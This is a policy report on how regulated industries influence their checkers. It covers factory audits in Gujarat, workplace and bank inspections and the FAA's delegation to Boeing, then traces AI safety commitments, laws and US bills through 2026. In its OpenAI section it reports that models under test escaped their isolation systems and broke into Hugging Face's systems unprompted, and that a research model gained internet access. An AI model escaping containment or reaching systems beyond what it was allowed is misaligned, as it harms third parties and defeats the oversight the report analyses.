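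Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The parts also depend on one another. A central pool would achieve little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and without rechecks an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy payments began, which is some separate evidence that the payments had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else happening at the same time might have caused the jump.

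Rechecks can deter cheating even if they are fairly rare. If an auditor falsified readings at ten factories, and each factory had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. Industry had already gone to court to get rid of the old audit scheme, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the audits. It lost, but the case shows how weak enforcement can become an argument for repeal.

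### More visits, chosen at random

The same researchers ran a second trial in Gujarat alongside the first, this time with the regulator's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not use them to target factories they suspected of violations. The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly.

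The likely reason is that the random visits found few extreme polluters. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the trial's main result. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, and that better measurement would reduce emissions.

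The two Gujarat studies are compatible because random assignment took away different things: the factory's power to choose its auditor in the first study, and the inspectors' freedom to follow their suspicions in the second. A law could assign auditors at random and still let government inspectors decide whom to visit. But inspectors with this freedom can also stay away from a company with powerful friends, which the second study was not designed to detect.

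### Workplace inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure when officials choose the targets. Inspectors often visit a workplace after a bad year for accidents, and the next year would probably have been better even without the inspection. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate for this kind of inspection.

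California's workplace safety agency created a natural experiment by picking some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The true reduction in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%.

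If employers had reported fewer injuries without making work safer, the number of claims would have fallen by more than their cost, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide. Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had found no effect on jobs or wages, and no reduction in sales or credit ratings.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the three researchers' later study of federal inspections, which targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. The inspections reduced serious injuries by about 9% over five years. The researchers estimated that better targeting could have prevented about twice as many injuries, which supports the Gujarat finding that it matters where inspectors go.

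Random visits may have worked better in California because the study there compared a visit with no visit, while the Gujarat trial added visits to a system that already had many. The regulator had inspected almost 80% of the factories in the audit experiment during the year before the experiment began. A first inspection probably achieves more than a third or fourth, unless inspectors have a reason to return.

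### Two supervisors for the same bank

Each American bank with a state charter is supervised by a state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two agencies take turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's condition, so the rotation works much like an experiment. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used it to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010.

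Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners rated banks 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating over time. They made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners rely most on judgement. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held slightly more capital.

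Some banks prepared for the tougher federal examiners. Their reported bad loans and costs began to change in the six months before a federal examination. A fixed rotation protects against a company choosing its own monitor, but it also lets the company predict when the stricter monitor will come.

Before the rotation began, both agencies examined each bank every year. The change was meant to save banks paperwork, but it also halved how often they faced federal examiners. Their ratings improved by about 0.08 points compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign of softer supervision. The banks also reported fewer bad loans, which could mean that they had become safer or that they admitted to fewer problems when federal examiners came less often.

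Banks that state examiners rated much more leniently than federal examiners did were more likely to end up in serious trouble, and states with larger gaps in ratings had more bank failures. This suggests that the gap did not arise simply because federal examiners were too harsh. Federal examinations also had no detectable effect on the growth of lending. This evidence is only a correlation, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to some states and strict ones to others.

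Local economic conditions explained more of the leniency than any other factor tested. A typical increase in a state's unemployment widened the gap by about half, so state examiners were most lenient when banks most needed scrutiny. States that spent more of their budget on training had somewhat smaller gaps. A state whose jobs and tax revenue depended on AI developers would have a similar reason to be lenient with them.

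The effect of who pays for supervision is less clear. States fund bank supervision through fees that rise with a bank's size, while the two federal agencies charge these banks nothing for examinations. State examiners were especially lenient towards large banks. The fees could explain this, but so could the fact that large banks employ more people and are harder to understand, and the study could not separate these explanations.

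### Criticism and the next job

Agarwal and colleagues collected the online CVs of former state bank examiners and found that states whose examiners more often moved to private finance had smaller gaps between state and federal ratings. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as many people worry, regulators go easy on companies that might later hire them. The researchers suggest that these states had better examiners, whom banks wanted to hire. But the study compares whole states, so it cannot show how any one examiner treated a future employer. Laws restricting which jobs state utility commissioners can take after leaving office have lowered electricity prices, but only temporarily and only for industrial customers.

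Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that an honest regulator can go easy on a company to avoid criticism. State utility commissions control what electricity companies charge. If a company's costs fall, the commission can open a review to cut prices or do nothing. The company will complain publicly if the commission opens a review by mistake, but if the commission fails to open one when it should, the company will keep quiet and few other people will notice. Commissioners who doubt their own judgement and care what future employers will think of them are therefore tempted to do nothing.

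Leaver tested whether regulators are more influenced by companies' favours, as the theory of capture holds, or by fear of criticism. The test used records of state commissions and the privately owned electricity companies they regulate. If favours matter more, commissioners with longer terms should be softer, because the relationship has more time to develop. If fear of criticism matters more, they should be tougher, because their reputation with the next employer matters less. Commissions with longer terms opened more reviews when costs were falling, which is consistent with the second explanation.

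In the working-paper version, Leaver estimated that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 12 when a company's costs were lowest. Each extra year was associated with household electricity prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver put the saving at about $20 per household per year, assuming annual use of about 30,000 kilowatt-hours. At a more typical 9,000, the saving would be about $6.

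States choose the length of these terms, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Leaver adjusted statistically for other differences between states, but such adjustments can miss some of them. The theory still describes a real problem for AI regulators. An official who delays a harmless model will hear from its developer that day, but may hear nothing for years after approving a dangerous one.

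Leaver recommends longer terms to reduce this fear. The US nuclear regulator moves resident inspectors within seven years, but an inspector who moves to another plant still works for the same agency and does not need to impress a new employer.

### Boeing's in-house checkers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. The FAA once appointed them itself, but under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected, managed and paid them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees.

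Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing's checkers, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. That year Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it.

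The House transportation committee found that some of the checkers had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, a delay that Boeing judged could be catastrophic. Several checkers knew of the result, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the checkers who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

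Ending delegation would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. The FAA would also have needed many more specialists to do all the work itself, and American airlines had become much safer during the decades when the agency relied on company employees.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each checker and assign them advisers, and allowed it to fine companies that interfere with the checkers' work. Before the FAA delegates certain decisions about new safety-critical features, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. A two-year limit on representing aviation companies before the FAA now also applies to certification engineers who leave the agency.

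Under the new law, Boeing still pays the checkers. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against the checkers, but that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA had also taken back a simpler task in 2019, the final safety sign-off for each new 737 MAX. It kept that task after January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. In September 2025, after about six years of full FAA control, it let Boeing sign off some of the aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

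### Checking an AI safety test

An AI developer that could choose the laboratory that tested its models for biological-weapons risk, or choose its own IVO, would be in much the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old rules. The regulator could instead assign laboratories at random and pay them a flat fee from a levy on all developers. The fee would have to cover the cost of a demanding test. Assignments might also need to last several years. Duflo and colleagues point out that changing auditors often is wasteful when an auditor needs a long time to understand a client.

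Random assignment helps less if only two or three laboratories can do the work. Each laboratory would expect to be assigned to the same developers again, and its staff might hope to work for them. A permanent ban on taking jobs with developers could drive away the best specialists, so a temporary limit like the one for FAA engineers may be better.

An AI regulator would need to recheck a much larger share of the work than Gujarat did. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a laboratory wrongly passes three of the 20. If each model has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that the regulator rechecks at least one of those three is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. To raise that to 95%, it would have to recheck about 63% of all models, or about 13 a year, so it might be simpler to recheck all 20.

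## What has happened to AI safety commitments and rules since 2023

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and the American and European laws on frontier models have been in force for less than a year and a half. This very short record is the only direct evidence of how AI safety rules fare under pressure from AI companies. A rule with a 5% chance of ending each year has a 95% chance of lasting one year, but a rule with a 20% chance of ending each year still has an 80% chance, so lasting one year is weak evidence that a rule is durable. Rules that have already ended or changed are more informative, because they show who wanted the change and how hard it was to get.

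| Commitment or rule | Legally binding? | Who checks | Penalty for a breach | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | No | Anthropic, with some outside review | None | Made conditional on competitors in 2026 |
| OpenAI's promise to halt, 2023 | No | OpenAI | None | Reworded in 2025, under revision in 2026 |
| Reporting duty in President Biden's order, 2023 | Until January 2025 | Commerce Department | Prosecution, in theory | Revoked |
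| OpenAI's restructuring conditions, 2025 | Yes | Two state attorneys general | Court action | In force |
| EU duties for frontier models, 2025 | Yes | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover | In force, though other parts of the Act are late |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Yes | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowed before it took effect |
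| Federal release controls, 2026 | Partly | Federal officials | Loss of access to the market | Used twice in June |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Auditors the companies hire | None | Dates added in December |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability in advance and required stricter safeguards for any model that reached one. Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities got ahead of its safety measures.

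Anthropic then loosened the policy in small steps, listed in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the gap between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter gap had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard, which it first put into effect later that month, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

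Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some were probably good, but each change also made the promise easier to keep. But Anthropic (2026) says the promise pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some competitors have since built similar filters.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with two narrower ones. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a company is under most pressure to skip a safeguard. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other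 cases.

Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. It also found its thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Some of the strictest safeguards seemed impossible without government help, and the federal government had moved slowly. Its statement to the press more bluntly cited "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

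The argument about competitors is serious, and earlier versions of the policy had allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The rewrite required only a decision by Anthropic's board, in consultation with a trust that elects most of the directors, and nobody outside the company could have blocked it.

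Anthropic tightened its own disclosure rules at the same time. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in some cases must have an outside expert review it. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand such a review, and the reviewers have needed its approval. In July Anthropic committed to saying where it has cut material from the public version, but it also stopped sharing the complete report with every regular employee and now guarantees access to at least 200 of them.

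### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI made a similar promise in December 2023 in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The company said it would not release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk was still "critical".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of these, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI end the halt just by specifying the safeguards, although the framework separately requires it to reduce the risk during development. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the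 change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Both companies' promises therefore now depend partly on what their competitors do.

The promise to halt was nearly tested in the summer of 2026. During internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target the company. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

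By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company deserves suspicion when it rewrites a rule just as the rule is about to bind it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dissolved the team that ran its tests for dangerous capabilities and spread the work across several other teams.

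OpenAI's next steps were mostly stricter, however. It added monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing power. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out requirements for each stage from research to public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

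OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of each frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) before continuing the run. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind a nuclear operator writes.

Many of the conditions placed on nuclear plants after Three Mile Island have lasted, but the operators could not rewrite them. OpenAI can drop its November requirements at any time, and the pressure to do so will probably grow as people forget the Hugging Face incident.

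### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump, who had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, revoked it on 20 January 2025.

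The duty ended as soon as it was repealed, because it rested on the president's authority alone. The government's AI testing centre, which the Biden administration set up at about the same time as the duty, stayed open under a new name. State lawmakers borrowed the threshold of 10^26 operations, and CSIS found that it remains the reference point for most state bills.

### California's law and the framework it enforces

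California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue over $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state (normally within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns.

Each company writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version with a justification. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends letting companies write their own frameworks, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with the state trusting companies to choose their safeguards and then checking their claims.

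Within weeks, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the framework's High level for hacking. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but part of that requirement refers to models that can also work alone for long periods. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

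Companies have since separated their legal duties from their broader promises. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. California can probably enforce only what companies put in their compliance documents, which gives them a reason to leave out their more ambitious promises.

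The maximum fine is also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's income.

SB 53's coverage could also become outdated, because the law applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models above the threshold in May 2026, but companies rarely publish these figures, so the true number may be higher. An early draft would have required the attorney general to tell lawmakers if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk and to propose a remedy, but lawmakers removed that provision. EU officials can bring a smaller model under their strictest rules without a new law.

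California will also recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

### New York's law before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with its sponsors. The original text barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any of these state laws came to a licence condition. The changes removed that ban, along with the protection for whistleblowers and the compulsory outside evaluation. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

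Most of the changes weakened the law before it took effect, but a few strengthened it. The final version counts an incident as catastrophic at 50 deaths instead of 100, and it covers loss of human control over a model. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the later bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contains that duty. CSIS concludes that the most demanding approaches failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. Companies have little reason to fight a law that requires roughly what they already do, which may be why SB 53 has not yet been repealed.

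Illinois is an exception because its law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation. It will give an early indication of whether companies try to remove a more expensive duty after it has become law.

Congress could also override all three state laws at once. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and proposed to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones.

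### Europe's late duties

EU rules for frontier models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure their systems. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

Other parts of the EU's AI Act are running late. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that explain how to comply were also behind schedule. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's lawmakers settled on start dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into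 products such as medical devices.

Waiting for the standards was reasonable, since companies can hardly follow standards that do not exist. But industry experts do much of the writing, so companies have some influence over when the duties begin. The delay in effect temporarily exempted everyone the rules cover. Lawmakers did not waive the frontier-model duties, which were already in force and applied to fewer companies.

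### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and in October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to object in return for OpenAI accepting several conditions.

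OpenAI's charity keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the charity's board can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own framework would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

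These conditions are legally binding and have no end date, which makes them stronger on paper than anything in the company's frameworks. But as with the telecoms merger conditions, the company received what it wanted at the start, so the attorneys general can no longer withhold approval and would have to sue. OpenAI's safety committee is also part of the organisation it checks, and most of the charity's directors sat on the company's board when the deal closed. The committee deliberates in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding it is.

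### Federal control without a licensing law

Until the spring of 2026 the Trump administration mostly opposed AI regulation. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and officials began to consider reviewing such models before release. President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for such reviews and stated that it did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

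On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. CSIS describes the directive as barring anyone who was not a US citizen. In practice it took the models off the public market, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had planned to open the model to everyone that day, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, according to Axios.

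No other AI rule has been enforced so quickly. The export controls were legally binding, and although the request to OpenAI was not, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The other tests are harder to apply. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike or whether the standard has changed.

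The controls' purpose is also in dispute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without published criteria, a court would struggle to tell a safety decision from a punishment, as in the dispute over ABC's licences. Officials can also lift such controls in ten days, as quickly as they can impose them, and Anthropic was selling a later version of Fable to the public by November.

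### Who the testing centre answers to

The US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told agencies to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The centre has agreements to test models from five developers before release.

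In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

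The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs both. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

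The end of publication may matter more than the change in reporting lines, because secrecy makes regulatory capture easier in Laffont and Tirole's model. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that companies want a weak inspector.

### An accord with dates but no penalties

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and form a board committee to review the results. The president called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

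The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
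| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to have met and reviewed compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This requirement is a direct response to incidents such as the one at Hugging Face.

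The companies will write the standards they are audited against, and they will hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits and no penalty for missing the deadlines it does set. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules, when false reports of compliance were common. AI companies may behave better than those factories did, because they are much more visible and the White House is watching. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, could also bring a case against a company that misleads the public about its compliance.

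### Money on both sides

The companies spend far more on politics than they did when they made their first promises. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million that year, though it lobbies on many other subjects too.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Based on these three sums, opponents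 of strict rules have more than nine times as much money as supporters, but the sums leave out other donors and most of the 2026 campaign.

Broadcasters and the Bell companies faced no opposition from within their own industry comparable to Anthropic's donation. Patashnik found that durable reforms tend to divide their opponents, and AI companies are already divided. But Anthropic's support depends on one company's money and priorities, and the company has shown with its own policy that it will change course when competition increases.

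Several heads of these companies now ask for binding rules. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and he has since proposed legislation. Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, backed his call. OpenAI has also offered to help create international standards for when development should slow or stop.

Two explanations fit these requests. Anthropic's account of its own policy suggests that companies want a law because being careful alone would put any of them at too great a disadvantage. Stigler's theory suggests that they want a licence that keeps out smaller rivals. A law would need outside checks and penalties that hurt the largest developers to serve the first purpose, but not the second. The companies' record on such details is mixed. Brockman signed the September accord on OpenAI's behalf, and he is also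 one of the largest donors to the fund that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's law.

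## Enforcement triggers, end dates and monitors in the current US bills

The three frontier AI bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ on how the government would block a model, who would check the companies and when the duties would start. None is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law that President Trump opposed would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

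### Which proposals are licensing regimes

Federal proposals to license AI date back to at least 2023, when Sen. Blumenthal's office published a plan for an independent body that would license companies developing models such as GPT-4. To get a licence, a company would have had to test its models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

The next major proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was milder. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release, so it was not a licensing regime. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a model in an emergency. It has sat in committee since, according to LegiScan's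 *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has now revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill fits Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes close to meeting that definition. It would require models to meet federal safety standards and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release.

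The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, lets developers release a model unless the Secretary orders otherwise. But large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model. The Administrative Procedure Act counts a registration as a licence, but the bill states no ground for refusing one, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day. Only the IVOs, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers, need a licence in the ordinary sense.

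Anthropic had also been showing lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

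In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait resembles a nuclear hold point, but it would end after a set time rather than when an inspector is satisfied. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

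| Proposal | What can stop a model | Who checks | Licensing regime? | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Emergency order | IVO that the developer retains | No | Bill text |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Government order | IVOs | No | Summary by Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | IVOs | Yes | Summary by Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or a government order | Government evaluators inside companies | Nearly | Summary by Hashim and colleagues, and sponsors' statements |
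| Anthropic's October draft | Order based on imminent risk | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | No | Press reports |
| Amodei's November outline | Government order against risky training | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | No | Summaries of the essay |

### Stopping a model in an emergency

Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of a single incident causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same scale that Anthropic's draft uses. The model must have helped someone develop or release a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Lawful activities of the federal government, including military use, do not count.

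The Secretary does not have to act on such a finding, so a developer can lobby against an order even when the facts are clear.

The procedure's strong point is speed. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk, and can do so without warning if the danger leaves no time for it. Courts cannot review that order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one faces up to ten years in prison.

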